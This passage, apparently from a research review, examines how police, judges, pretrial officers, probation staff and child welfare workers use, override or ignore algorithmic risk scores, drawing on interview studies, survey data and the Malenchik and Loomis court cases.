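Interviews can explain behaviour that is easy to misread from usage records alone. Constables' accounts from Babuta's pilot suggest that they neglected a machine-learning tool in large part because the software was slow and their training was poor. A researcher who saw only the usage records might mistake this neglect for algorithm aversion.

Officers' accounts of how independent they are, like those of the officials Snow interviewed, are weaker evidence. A domestic violence specialist told Sandhu and Fussey that he felt disrespected by the idea of a machine replacing his expertise, which would give him a reason to play down any effect a forecast had on him. Staff in Berlin could have exaggerated the effect, since pressure from above is a convenient explanation for an unsuccessful patrol.

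Observation can help test these accounts. Marciniak recommends that researchers watch the meetings where police set priorities, instead of relying only on how officers describe themselves. Sandhu and Fussey attended police workshops and ethics panels, but used what they saw mainly to find interviewees and prepare questions. For *Predictive Policing*, Egbert and Krasmann (2019) combined 45 interviews with nine participant observations and 353 documents to study how forecasting software affected police practice.

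An observer can watch a Berlin planner send a patrol to a red square on the map, but cannot see where she would have sent it without the map. A force could measure how much the map changes these decisions with a trial like Dane County's. Interviews could then help explain the result, for example by showing whether planners had learned something from the map or feared a call from headquarters.

Babuta's fieldwork ended in May 2022, before the release of AI assistants like the one that produced false intelligence for West Midlands Police. The officers in the English studies knew when they were looking at a score, and some could open the records it was based on.

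## What interviews and observation show in courts and pretrial services

Pennsylvania's courts introduced a sentencing tool in July 2020, and hardly any judges used it. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties, along with probation officers and staff of the state sentencing commission, which developed the tool. Only two of the judges said they consulted it regularly, and neither could remember it affecting a decision.

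### A tool that judges ignored

The tool adds up points for facts such as age, gender and earlier convictions to give a score from 0 to 18. An offender under 21 gets five points for age, for example, while one over 49 gets none. Judges never see the score, but their sentencing form shows the words "Additional Information" if the offender is low or high risk, and "NA" if the risk is typical. "Additional Information" is a suggestion to order a pre-sentence report, which might help the judge decide whether the offender is suitable for an alternative sentence.

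This odd design resulted from a long dispute. The state legislature ordered the commission to develop a tool in 2010. Between 2017 and 2019 the commission received over 100 public submissions, most of them hostile, and many critics warned of racial bias. The commission removed the most controversial parts one by one, including the display of the score. The remaining tool could at most change how often judges ordered reports, and none of the judges Pruss interviewed wanted to change that. Some ordered a report after every trial and some almost never did. Nearly half found the reports unhelpful, because in many counties they contained little that a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant.

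Many judges also knew very little about the tool. Several asked Pruss to show them where its recommendation appeared on the form. Another called a supervising judge during the interview, unable to believe that the county had such a tool. Commission staff said the pandemic had disrupted their information campaign. One judge was attending an online training session in the background while talking to Pruss, so ordinary judicial training may not have helped much either.

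Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms does not explain why judges ignored the tool. About half worried that a formula would overlook a defendant's humanity, and some worried about racial bias, but these were usually secondary reasons. Most wanted more data when sentencing. One self-described "cheerleader" for risk assessment preferred the more detailed tool that local probation officers already used.

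Only 15 of the 86 judges Pruss approached agreed to be interviewed. They were probably more interested in risk assessment than their colleagues, so the tool may have had even less effect on the other judges. The commission's own analysis also found no change in how often judges ordered reports.

A judge who has never noticed a label keeps deciding as she did before, but without having considered the tool's advice. One judge did consider the advice and rejected it. A report can take 60 days or more, and this judge would not keep a defendant in jail for another eight weeks just because of a computer program. For a low-risk person facing a short sentence, following the tool's advice could have meant more time in jail.

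Pruss treats the Pennsylvania tool as evidence against risk assessment in general, because it took a decade to produce and changed nothing. But the tool is a weak test of risk scores, because the judges did not see any. Kentucky's recommendation against money bail, which was hard for judges to overlook, did change their decisions.

### Scores as support for a decision

Bail judges are more likely to notice a score because pretrial officers present it at the hearing. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled these hearings in four large urban counties between July 2022 and July 2023, and observed 50 hours of hearings in one of the counties. The judges relied on scores in some cases and dismissed them in others, depending on the pressures they faced.

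One pressure was time, since a typical hearing lasted about five minutes. A judge whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown said he looked for the reasons behind a high score to see whether he agreed with it. But he found scores most useful when he had rushed into court without reading the file, which was when he was least able to check them. Spanish police reportedly also relied more on VioGén when their workload grew.

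The law also gave judges competing duties to protect the public and to impose the least restrictive conditions they could. Judge Garcia described setting aside a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 grams of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal record. Months later, Esthappan watched her detain a man with a low score whose charge involved a high-capacity gun magazine. Garcia told the court that the weapon outweighed the score.

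Garcia's reasons were not equally strong. The tool did not count weapons, so the magazine was new information, although she still had to assume that it made the man more dangerous. The older man's record was already in his score, so to reject the score as a forecast, she had to believe that the tool gave old convictions too much weight. She may instead have thought that such a small amount of crack did not justify strict conditions, which is a judgement more about fairness than risk.

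Judges were also afraid of bad publicity. In one county, they described a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid any decision they would not want to read about the next day. In most hearings that Esthappan observed, the judge began by announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the court's decisions. When a score was inconvenient, judges would say "despite the risk score" and give a brief moral assessment of the case.

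Esthappan concludes that judges invoke scores selectively to justify punitive decisions, which expands the discretion the tool was meant to limit. The interviews are better evidence of selective use than of a punitive effect. Garcia was lenient in one case and strict in the other, and Judge Hall admitted sometimes citing a score to justify setting bond for someone the victim wanted locked up. There is still good reason to expect selective use to favour detention, because the public blames judges for a bad release but rarely for unnecessary detention. But Esthappan acknowledges that the study did not systematically measure how judges' use of scores affected their decisions.

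### Scores as a check on intuition

A risk score might also make judges stop and think. *The Intuitive-Override Model*, by DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, draws on a theory that judges mostly decide by fast intuition and should check it with slower, deliberate reasoning. For example, if a judge is about to jail a man because the charge sounds alarming, a low score might lead her to ask what in his record suggests he would offend again.

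DeMichele and colleagues used this theory to interpret interviews with judges in three American cities that adopted the PSA early, but did not test it. Their article does not give the number of judges. A few of the interviews fit the theory. One judge found it hard to accept the release of someone charged with a serious burglary, although data from a million cases suggested he was not a danger. Another said her court used to consider where defendants worked and their ties to the community, which made release less likely for poor and homeless people. She said the court had stopped doing this, partly because of the PSA.

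The judges who liked the PSA best tended to say that it confirmed decisions they had already made. They thought it would be more useful to younger, less experienced colleagues. A score used only for confirmation cannot correct a judge's intuition, though it may make her more confident in it.

Experienced judges in Pennsylvania also thought a risk tool would mainly help newer judges. Nine of the 15 told Pruss that judges dislike being told what to do, but none of the nine thought this applied to them.

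Survey answers also depend on how judges see themselves. Bechtel and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of places that use the PSA, in which 80% of judges said it "always" or "often" informed their release decisions, while 33% saw the loss of discretion as a weakness. Judges could truthfully say that the score informs their decisions even if it has never changed any of them.

One judge told DeMichele and colleagues that judges are right about 50% of the time, the tool about 60%, and the two together about 80%. Those figures were only the judge's impression, and in Green and Chen's experiment, members of the public who saw a risk score did not make more accurate predictions than the score alone. But judges can draw on more information. In domestic violence cases, for example, they wanted victims' statements, police reports and lethality assessments, none of which the PSA uses.

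### One assessment before the judge sees it

Judges at bail hearings usually see a finished report prepared by pretrial officers. In *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) studied these officers through 74 interviews and visits to eight jurisdictions. Riley shadowed officers, attended bail hearings and visited two jails. Forty-eight of the interviewees worked in Virginia, where all 35 pretrial agencies use the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument. Officers there score a defendant partly from an interview, and a statewide grid combines the defendant's risk level with the type of charge to recommend release or detention.

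When a pretrial officer in Virginia comes to interview a man held in jail after his arrest, she needs the jail staff to bring him to her. If they ask only whether he wants to talk to "pretrial", without explaining the term, he may well refuse. Pretrial officers in one area suspected that jail staff falsely reported refusals to avoid arranging interviews. Without an interview, the man gets no risk score, and the judge may take the missing score as a sign that he would not cooperate.

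In this case the man agrees. He works 24 hours a week doing odd jobs and had drug treatment eight years ago. The points and bands below are invented, but they show how two officers could reach different results using interpretations that Riley heard from real officers.

| Fact | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours a week of odd jobs | Employed: 0 points | Not employed: 1 point |
| Drug treatment eight years ago | No history of drug abuse: 0 points | History of drug abuse: 2 points |
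| Criminal record and current charge | 4 points | 4 points |
| Total | 4 (medium risk) | 7 (high risk) |
| Recommendation | Release with supervision | Detain |

Two officers at the same agency gave Riley different rules on employment. One counted any work that took up 20 hours a week, reasoning that the question was really about how people spend their time. The other required 30 hours and did not count odd jobs. The state manual says that treatment "in the past" can indicate a history of drug abuse, without specifying how far back to look. One officer looked for explicit evidence such as treatment or a conviction, while an officer elsewhere relied on her conversation with the defendant.

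Officer B may then notice that the man is close to the cut-off. One officer told Riley that in such cases he would "play with" the answers on employment and drugs to see whether the recommendation changed. Usually it didn't, but when it did, he sometimes gave the defendant the better result if he thought it was legitimate. Because he could see the effect of an answer before settling on it, the score partly reflected his own view of what should happen to the defendant.

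The officer can also override the recommendation openly by giving the court a written explanation. Under state guidelines, officers should not do this in more than 15% of cases. An officer who has reached the limit can leave the recommendation alone and describe "aggravating" circumstances in the report, which may have the same effect on the judge. A count of formal overrides would not include these descriptions or any changes to the answers. Officers also differ in how often they want to intervene. One thought nobody should ever override the tool, while another did it so often that the state questioned him.

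Officers sometimes override the tool to serve aims it leaves out. One officer would not recommend release for a homeless person who used heroin every day and had no family or friends, because she expected that person to end up back in jail or dead. The tool estimates the risk that someone will miss court or be arrested again, not the risk of an overdose. She was concerned for the person's welfare, so a judge who read her recommendation as a forecast of crime would misunderstand it.

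Some officers also override the tool to protect themselves. One said that he never recommended bond for people charged with rape, in case he got the blame for a later attack. He was willing to overrule the computer and said, "let the judge override me". After prosecutors blamed officers personally for the tool's recommendations, one agency began printing a disclaimer on every report saying that the recommendations did not reflect its staff's opinions.

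The officer may expect the judge to correct an overcautious recommendation in the report, but the judge may follow it because she hopes it will protect her if something goes wrong. In that case, the man stays in jail even though neither of them has concluded that he should.

### What a judge can miss

A judge who believes the score is mechanical will probably look at the two totals in the table and think a man with seven points is more dangerous than a man with four, when the only difference may be which officer was on duty. She may also count the same fact twice if the officer scores the man for drug abuse and mentions it again in the written comments. And she may believe that the officer's opinion and the computer's score are independent, when the officer supplied some of the answers used to calculate the score.

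How wrong a judge is to consider a risk score neutral depends on the tool. In Esthappan's study, Judge Johnson described his county's tool as neutral and "right down the middle". The tool used only criminal history, so officers had less opportunity to affect the score, though they still added information from interviews to the case file. A Virginia judge would have less reason to consider the score neutral.

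The PSA needs no interview, but it still leaves room for discretion. Someone has to decide which local offences count as violent. A manager in a rural county told Riley that her state had let each jurisdiction decide how to fill in the software's fields. Kentucky avoids some of this variation by having state-run call centres calculate the scores. Its officers still write reports on defendants' finances and drug use, and can emphasise facts that favour release or detention. In another place with no formal override policy, the head of pretrial services took cake to judges' meetings and arranged for her supervisors' written accounts to be included in the case documents.

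Stricter rules would make scores more consistent but leave officers less room for judgement. If Virginia required 30 hours of formal employment, both officers would have to mark the man as unemployed, even if his odd jobs kept him as busy and settled as a regular job would. Riley points out that officers' judgement can be especially useful in unusual cases. The judge could benefit from that judgement if the report included "odd jobs, 24 hours a week" and "treatment ended eight years ago" next to the score. She could then decide for herself how much those facts mattered.

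### Resistance in a police department and a court

Brayne and Christin (2020), in *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, compared how a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court received predictive tools. According to Pruss's summary, police and legal professionals both feared that managers would use the tools to monitor them and limit their discretion. They resisted by "foot-dragging" (using the tools slowly or not at all) and by making the data less useful. In examples Riley gives from the same body of research, police officers ignored predicted crime hotspots and interfered with patrol car antennas so that managers could not listen to them.

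Fear of surveillance is a weaker explanation in Pennsylvania, where nobody was using the sentencing tool to monitor judges. Pruss found that some judges resented limits on their discretion, but most complied with sentencing guidelines, which restrict them much more than the tool, which only adds a two-word label to a form.

Pruss found some support for Brayne and Christin's argument that predictive tools move discretion to less visible places. Probation officers had wide discretion in preparing pre-sentence reports, and in one county they recommended a specific sentence. Riley similarly describes important decisions moving from courtrooms to jail cells, where the public cannot see them.

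The evidence is stronger on where discretion is now than on whether the tools moved it there. Neither Pruss nor Riley observed the same offices before a tool was in use, so probation officers may always have had considerable influence over sentences. But a tool clearly adds a number that can hide an officer's judgement. A judge who read "he seems unreliable" would know this was somebody's opinion, but she may not recognise the same opinion when it reaches her as two extra points on a risk score.

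### More autonomy or less accountability

Judge Hall's use of scores best supports the claim that a tool can enlarge a judge's autonomy. The law requires him to impose the least restrictive conditions that will work, but a frightened or angry victim wants the defendant in jail. Hall might give in to that pressure without a score, but a score gives him evidence to point to when he does what he believes the law requires. If Albright's theory is right, Kentucky's recommendation may have protected judges from pressure in a similar way.

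The objection to the judge's approach is that the score he cites to the victim may not be his actual reason for releasing the defendant. He says the score is sometimes "a justification". If he had already decided on release and would have ignored a high score, the victim and the prosecutor could spend the hearing arguing about the score without affecting the outcome. A judge who wanted to detain people could use high scores in the same way. The defendant's lawyer might then prove the score wrong without changing the decision, because the judge had another reason.

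Both readings can be true of the same decision. A judge who uses a score strategically can more easily act on her own judgement, but she is harder to hold to account unless she also gives her real reasons. Hall could explain that he expects the defendant to return to court, that the law therefore favours release, and that the score supports his view. He would keep most of his protection, and the victim would know what he had actually decided.

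Court transcripts could help show whether a judge cites a score as honest support for a decision or as a convenient excuse. Esthappan recommends studying them to measure how scores affect decisions. Researchers could also check whether a judge mentions scores only when they support her view, and whether she gives the same weight to equally strong scores that contradict it. Judge Garcia would do fairly well on the first test, because she openly acknowledged the low score before detaining the man with the magazine. His lawyer could challenge her reason, but an officer's unspoken rule that odd jobs don't count as work would be much harder to challenge.

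## The effects of information, time, understanding and accountability

Researchers have suggested four conditions to explain why some officials correct a risk assessment tool's mistakes and others follow them: access to the information behind the score, time to read it, some understanding of what the tool counts, and a reason to care whether the score is right. For example, a bail judge who sees a score of seven cannot tell that two of the points came from drug treatment eight years ago unless she has the officer's answers in front of her. The most direct evidence on these conditions comes from a child welfare hotline, and there is hardly any from police custody.

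### Several sources of information

Officials who have facts from other sources can notice when a tool's risk score doesn't fit those facts. In an example from outside criminal justice, staff at Allegheny County's child welfare hotline did so when a fault made some scores wrong.

The fault sometimes made the software read a figure about a family as zero when the true figure was higher. A family with a long history of child welfare cases could therefore get a low score, even though staff could see that history in the county's records. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. The figures below are for cases in which staff saw a score between 11 and 15 out of 20.

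| Correct score | Staff chose to investigate | County accepted the family for services after investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the score on the screen | Almost 60% | More than 50% |
| The same or lower | About 30% | 15% |

Staff investigated the under-scored families about twice as often as the others, and the social workers who then visited were much more likely to decide that those families needed help.

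Staff were worse at correcting scores that were too high. Very high scores flagged a case, and staff then needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate it. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those that should not have been flagged. Below the top scores, staff showed no clear sign of correcting overestimates. A wrongly flagged family is comparable to a defendant in court whose score is too high because of an error in his record.

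Staff may not have known that anything was wrong. A worker who never looked at the score would also have investigated families with mistakenly low scores more often, because she would have responded to their real history. But staff did pay some attention to the tool. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the cases that deserved a flag, up from 58%, while the overall share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45%. They seem to have used the score alongside what they already knew.

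De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still search the records, had time to do so, and had learned the job before the tool arrived. They could not test these explanations because they studied past decisions and could not vary the conditions. They also ask whether staff who had never worked without a score would do as well.

The nearest equivalent in criminal justice is the study of arithmetic mistakes in sentencing recommendations. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that the Maryland judges in that study tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were too low for violent offences. Hotline staff had mostly corrected in the other direction. Officials who have the facts may be able to correct a tool's mistakes, but their own inclinations probably also affect which ones they correct.

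The evidence on police officers is much weaker. *Will AI tools make better police officers?* (Karanasios, 2026), written with Federico Iannacci, reports that AI works best in English forces when officers combine its output with their own operational experience. The two researchers have worked with police forces in England, but they describe their study as unpublished and give no counts or comparisons. They also conclude that officers must trust and mistrust an AI recommendation at the same time. In a control room, this might mean sending a car because the software rates a call as urgent, while still asking the caller questions that could prove the rating wrong.

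### When more information adds noise

A second source helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose two sources each estimate a man's risk with a typical error of 10 percentage points, and an officer takes the average:

typical error of the average = 10 × √((1 + r) / 2)

Here r is the correlation between the two sources' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If r is 0, the typical error falls to about 7 points. If r is 0.8, perhaps because both sources rely on the same arrest records, it falls only to 9.5. The officer may still feel that the two sources confirm each other.

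As AI summaries become more common, officers may find it harder to recognise mistakes repeated across documents. The Leveson Review, a government-commissioned review of the criminal courts in England and Wales, recommends that police and prosecutors use AI to summarise case files. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026) points out that this could change how much information probation officers receive when writing pre-sentence reports. If a summary omits a victim's account of being strangled, the police file, the prosecutor's note and the probation report could all describe the assault as minor.

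Northumbria University's *The Use of Probabilistic AI in Law Enforcement* (2026) also warns about AI outputs that feed into further automated processes. In *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026) identified 17 risks across 15 policing tasks that language models might perform, and considered how these risks could affect a case later on. These are forecasts, although the fictitious football match in West Midlands Police intelligence shows that an AI error can pass from one organisation to another.

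A language model is also an unreliable second opinion on risk. *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment* (2025), a small pilot with synthetic cases, compared human experts with language models, all using a structured guide to assessing the risk of violence. The models gave higher risk scores than the experts and relied more on facts that cannot change, such as past offences. A probation officer who already has a score based on criminal history might therefore learn little from a chatbot and become more worried about the offender.

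People can also give too much weight to facts that the tool rightly ignores, as the weaker bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did with missing telephone numbers. Snow explored this problem by interviewing 13 children's services practitioners in Britain and the United States. She described to them a boy whom a tool rated low risk apart from poor school attendance. She then said that staff had taken no action in an almost identical case a week earlier, and the child had turned out to be suffering abuse. Several practitioners said they would now be more cautious about the boy.

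Snow interprets this as recall bias, in which a memorable case distorts a person's judgement. She had designed the story to provoke an emotional response, and some practitioners admitted to being worried or "overly sensitive". But a recent failure in a nearly identical case is also some evidence that such cases are riskier than they look. It is sensible for a practitioner to ask one more question because of it, but treating every child with poor attendance as high risk for the next month would probably make her assessments less reliable.

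### Time to check

Staff can read a risk score in a few seconds, but they may have to ring a hospital, knock on a neighbour's door or read years of case notes to find a fact that contradicts it. An organisation that gives staff time to read scores but not to check them can still truthfully claim that they consider every score.

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks can make people rely too much on automated advice. There is little evidence from criminal justice. Spanish police reportedly relied more on VioGén when the pandemic added to their workload, and one American bail judge found scores most useful when he had not read the file. Both examples fit this research, but neither shows whether the officials would have decided differently with more time.

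Most of the discussion about probation concerns "professional curiosity", roughly the habit of asking further questions instead of accepting the first account. For example, an officer might wonder why a man who never misses an appointment has stopped mentioning his girlfriend. Weaver, Gillon and colleagues (2026) argue in *What do I not know?* that good risk assessment depends on this curiosity and on critical thinking, and that structural, relational and emotional pressures limit both.

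For *Lifting the lid on Pandora's box*, Phillips and colleagues (2024) interviewed 49 probation practitioners in England and Wales about barriers to professional curiosity. The criminal justice writer Russell Webster, summarising the study, lists limited time for developing skills as one barrier. An officer who has never learned what to ask might spend a few extra minutes on a case rereading the score, so adding those minutes would not solve that problem.

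In a paper published by the probation inspectorate, McClory-Tiarks and colleagues argue that heavy workloads could make staff more likely to defer to AI. They do not measure this effect, which would be hard to do at present because the Probation Service mainly uses AI for administrative work. One such tool, Justice Transcribe, turns meetings into written notes and summaries. It summarised more than 800,000 meetings between October 2025 and June 2026 and reportedly halved the time staff spent on notes.

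The time saved depends on how carefully staff check the result. Suppose an officer used to spend 20 minutes writing up a meeting and now spends 10. She saves time only if checking takes less than 10 minutes, and replaying the recording would take 40, so she will probably rely on her memory. That may work well on the same afternoon, but it won't help a colleague who takes over the case next year and has only the notes.

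McClory-Tiarks and colleagues warn that having to check outputs could increase administrative work or shift it to other people. When Hertfordshire police tried using language models to draft witness statements, officers saved time, but disclosure officers and prosecutors had more work because they had to disclose every version. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues also suggest that taking notes by hand may help an officer engage with the person in front of her. If so, some of the time the software saves is time she would have spent listening.

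Other software could make checking quicker. The Probation Service's case management system, nDelius, now has a search function that finds notes by meaning, even if the wording or spelling differs. An officer who doubts that a man has stopped drinking could search for "drunk" and find a note from last spring saying he smelled of lager. An AI summary of his file would be quicker to read, but it might leave that note out. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues do not report how often staff use the search to challenge an assessment.

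### Understanding the tool

Virginia's sentencing tool shows why "understanding" a tool can mean several things. It applies to drug and property offenders for whom state guidelines recommend jail or prison. If an offender scores below a cut-off, the tool recommends an alternative, such as supervised probation or drug treatment.

A judge who knows the tool's inputs will realise that it already counts youth, and will be less likely to count it again. If she knows its error rates, she can decide how much weight the result deserves. When the state retested the tool in 2012, 12% of lower-risk drug offenders had a new felony conviction within three years of release, compared with 44% of higher-risk ones, so most of the higher-risk group had none.

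A judge also has to know what the tool leaves out, such as whether treatment would help. In an early version, an unemployed, unmarried man under 20 started with nine points, and any further points ruled out a recommendation for an alternative sentence. Judges and probation officers accepted that such men often reoffended, but believed they also most needed services. A judge who sends one of them to drug treatment may therefore still fully accept the tool's forecast.

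Researchers posted a survey to all 161 of Virginia's circuit court judges in late 2017 and early 2018, and 85 replied. Eight in ten said they were familiar or very familiar with the risk assessment tool. About half said they always or almost always considered its result, and another third said they usually did. About half said they gave the tool and their own experience equal weight, while a third said they relied mainly on experience.

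These answers may overstate how well judges understand the tool. A judge who calls herself familiar with it may know its questions but not how often it is wrong, and the researchers found that judges had received almost no training on it. Judges who replied may also have known more than those who did not. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers could not check whether judges who felt familiar with the tool followed it more often.

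Sentencing records from the 2016 financial year show that only 42% of low-risk offenders and 23% of higher-risk offenders received an alternative sentence. Individual judges gave alternatives to between 7% and 85% of the low-risk people they sentenced. Lack of understanding is unlikely to be the main reason alternatives were not used more, because a judge who understands and agrees with a recommendation may still have nowhere to send the offender. Seven in ten judges said that local alternatives were less than adequate, and one wrote that people waited 13 weeks for a first mental health interview. Judges also gave more alternative sentences in places with more treatment.

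Similarly, Jill Viglione and colleagues found that probation officers in two American districts nearly always completed a risk and needs assessment but rarely linked the scores to their decisions about supervision.

Snow's interviews give closer evidence on understanding, though again from outside criminal justice. Nine of the 13 practitioners combined the tool with their own judgement, five ignored it and one deferred to it; some did more than one of these. Those who combined the two could usually name many of the tool's data sources and describe its limits. One knew that her tool's data were out of date, so she used it to choose which children to discuss and gave other agencies two weeks to gather current information on them.

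Those who ignored the tool tended to know little about it. One thought it used only old data, although it received regular updates. Others assumed that software could not take account of written observations, but two of the three tools in the study used case notes. The same mistake could lead someone who did follow the tool to count a concern twice, for example by adding her worry about a chaotic home to a score that already reflected it.

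Snow found that some practitioners who had received the same training understood the same tool very differently, so better training may not be enough to make people use tools well. People who like a tool may take more interest in how it works. Some of her sites had not yet put their tools into everyday use, so practitioners there were describing what they expected to do.

Snow's categories can also make good practice look like a failing. She classed one practitioner as ignoring the tool partly because the practitioner would still ring the school about a child's attendance even if the tool put it at 100%. A phone call is an easy way to find out that the tool is wrong, and this kind of check seems to have helped in Allegheny County.

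A tool's error rate is most useful to decision-makers who can compare it with their own. One of Snow's practitioners objected that the tool might not be "100% accurate every time", a standard that no social worker meets. Many of the 137 American judges in a small, unrepresentative survey by Steven Chanenson and Jordan Hyatt believed that their own judgement was more accurate than a risk assessment at sentencing. Judges have little chance to test this belief, because nobody sends them a record of what the people they sentenced did next.

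The hotline staff in Allegheny County corrected many scores without being told how the tool had calculated them. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, or persuaded staff that they no longer needed to look at the original records. Explanations also did not increase Dutch police officers' trust in advice. An official who can phone the school may therefore have less need to understand the formula than one who has only the score.

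People who use language models also need to know how to word their questions, because the wording affects the answer. Iriss, a Scottish social work charity, includes this skill in what it calls AI literacy. An officer who asks for "evidence that this man is dangerous" will probably get a different summary from one who asks what has changed since his last offence.

### Reasons and blame

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on cockpit automation in which people who had to answer for their performance were less prone to automation bias. They suggest that this could matter for elected judges, who are in the public eye. However, a pilot will be blamed for a crash whether she followed the autopilot or ignored it, while a bail judge is mainly blamed for releases that go wrong. Accountability may therefore lead the judge to release fewer people without making her assess cases more carefully.

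The effect of having to give reasons also depends on which decisions need them, as it did for the custody sergeant who had to explain bail but not detention. In 2013 Kentucky's Supreme Court ordered judges to give written reasons if they set cash bail for people whom the PSA rated as low or moderate risk. Some judges wrote only "flight risk" or "danger", so the rule took them little effort and did little to make them reconsider.

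Virginia's judges do not have to explain why they refused a low-risk offender an alternative sentence. In the survey, six in ten thought that requiring written reasons would lead judges to use alternatives more often, but two-thirds opposed the requirement. One estimated that writing the reasons would take between 3 and 10 minutes per sentencing and slow the courts down.

Going by the records, explaining these decisions would probably take judges little time. In 2016 judges refused 1,963 low-risk offenders an alternative. At 3 to 10 minutes each, the explanations would have taken between 98 and 327 hours across the state, or an average of between about 37 minutes and two hours a year for each of the 161 judges. If judges had also explained their decisions to grant alternatives to low-risk offenders, the average total would have been between one and three and a half hours each. Judges in busy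 courts would spend longer than average, and a judge with a full list may resent even three minutes. Still, the time required is a weak reason to demand no explanation at all.

One proposal would let judges choose a reason from a drop-down menu. Doing so takes no more thought than writing "danger", but it could distinguish judges who disagree with the forecast from those who have no treatment programme nearby. The state could then give the first group evidence about the tool and fund treatment near the second.

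Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval for overrides instead of written reasons. Staff still overrode the tool, leaving about a third of flagged cases uninvestigated. The requirement may have discouraged some good overrides, but the researchers did not test this by comparing it with a system in which staff could decide alone.

Fear of blame can look like automation bias. Only one practitioner in Snow's study deferred to a tool. She initially said that its flags would not guide her decision, but when Snow described a child who seemed fine in person but had five flags, she said she would investigate immediately. Snow points out that the practitioner may have been avoiding a risk rather than trusting the software. Closing a case against her own judgement because of a low score would have been better evidence of deference, but nobody in the study did this.

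Phillips and colleagues note that inspection reports in England and Wales often criticise probation staff for a lack of professional curiosity. They argue that this criticism holds staff to account but also limits their discretion, because it directs them to put risk first and to assess it in a particular way. An officer who expects an inspector to ask why she missed a warning sign has much more reason to investigate a high score than to question whether it is too high.

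With AI, it may also be unclear who would be responsible for a mistake. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues ask whether it would be the practitioner who followed the output, the organisation that introduced the system or the developers who designed it. They warn that practitioners may have to defend outputs they cannot explain. They also expect some practitioners to follow a high-risk rating despite doubting it, because departing from it could damage their reputation.

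### The conditions in five settings

The effects of these conditions depend on each other. Extra time does little for a judge who has only the score to look at, and she can't benefit much from a full case file without time to read it. Even with both, she may still follow the tool if she will be blamed for departing from it.

In the table, "measured" means researchers counted real decisions or ran an experiment. "Reported" means officials described the effect themselves, or a later work mentions a finding without giving the figures. "Inferred" means the claim follows from how the decision works but has not been tested directly. The table leaves out the child welfare findings.

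| Setting | Several sources | Time | Understanding | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police call | Inferred: officers can see the scene, but AI summaries may repeat errors in old records | Reported: Spanish officers relied more on VioGén when their workload grew | Measured: explanations did not change Dutch officers' trust in a mock tool's advice | Inferred: officers who may raise a rating but not lower it will tend towards caution |
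| Custody | Inferred: an officer who heard a threat can correct a low score | Inferred: a queue of detainees discourages checking | Inferred: officers who knew that HART's designers preferred overestimates could allow for them | Inferred: having to ring an inspector discourages overrides |
| Bail hearing | Measured: stronger judges used facts that the tool lacked, while weaker judges added noise | Reported: one judge found scores most useful when he had not read the file | Inferred: judges who do not know the inputs may count a fact twice | Measured: Kentucky's recommendation made judges more lenient. Inferred: it did so by reducing blame |
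| Sentencing | Measured: miscalculated recommendations still affected sentences in Maryland | Reported: a Virginia judge said written reasons would take 3 to 10 minutes | Reported: most Virginia judges who replied felt familiar with the tool. Inferred: familiarity improves its use | Reported: six in ten Virginia judges expected written reasons to increase alternatives |
| Probation | Inferred: summaries made earlier in a case may hide facts from the officer | Reported: limited time to develop skills hinders professional curiosity. Inferred: workload increases deference to AI | Inferred: officers cannot easily challenge outputs they cannot explain | Reported: inspectors criticise staff for too little curiosity. Inferred: this makes high scores harder to dismiss |

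## What the law requires of the human decision-maker

American courts have allowed judges to use risk scores at sentencing because the judge still makes the decision. European law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. Both approaches depend on a person exercising real judgement, but neither specifies how often that person must disagree with the tool.

### Indiana: the score as a supplement

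The defendant in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), an Indiana Supreme Court case, had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. Probation staff gave him a high-risk score of 41 on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), and a second questionnaire suggested that he was probably dependent on drugs or alcohol. The trial judge mentioned both results and sentenced him to six years, two of them suspended. Malenchik appealed, arguing that the judge should not have considered the scores.

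The court upheld Malenchik's sentence because other evidence supported it. He had a long criminal record, was on probation when he committed the offence and, in the judge's view, was dishonest and unwilling to change. The court held that judges may use a score to decide how someone serves a sentence, for example whether to suspend part of it or order treatment. They may not treat the score itself as an aggravating or mitigating circumstance, or use it to set the total length of the sentence.

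This distinction matters less to the defendant than it seems to, because a score that judges may not use to lengthen his sentence can still increase his time in prison. If one judge suspends two years of a six-year sentence and another suspends none, both sentences are six years long, but the second defendant faces two more years in prison.

The court also saw no problem with a judge considering both the score and the facts that produced it, because evidence at sentencing often overlaps. But this allows the double counting described earlier.

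In a companion case summarised by Indiana Courts (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court found no error in a judge's decision to disregard an LSI-R score. Indiana's judges can therefore consider a score or ignore it, and the court trusts them to give it appropriate weight. This leaves their discretion intact but gives an appeal court little help in detecting whether a score had undue influence.

### Wisconsin: limits and warnings

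The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) set stricter conditions. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

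Eric Loomis argued that the use of a COMPAS risk score at his sentencing had denied him due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. He said that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because the formula was a trade secret, that he was compared with a group instead of judged as an individual, and that the score took account of his sex.

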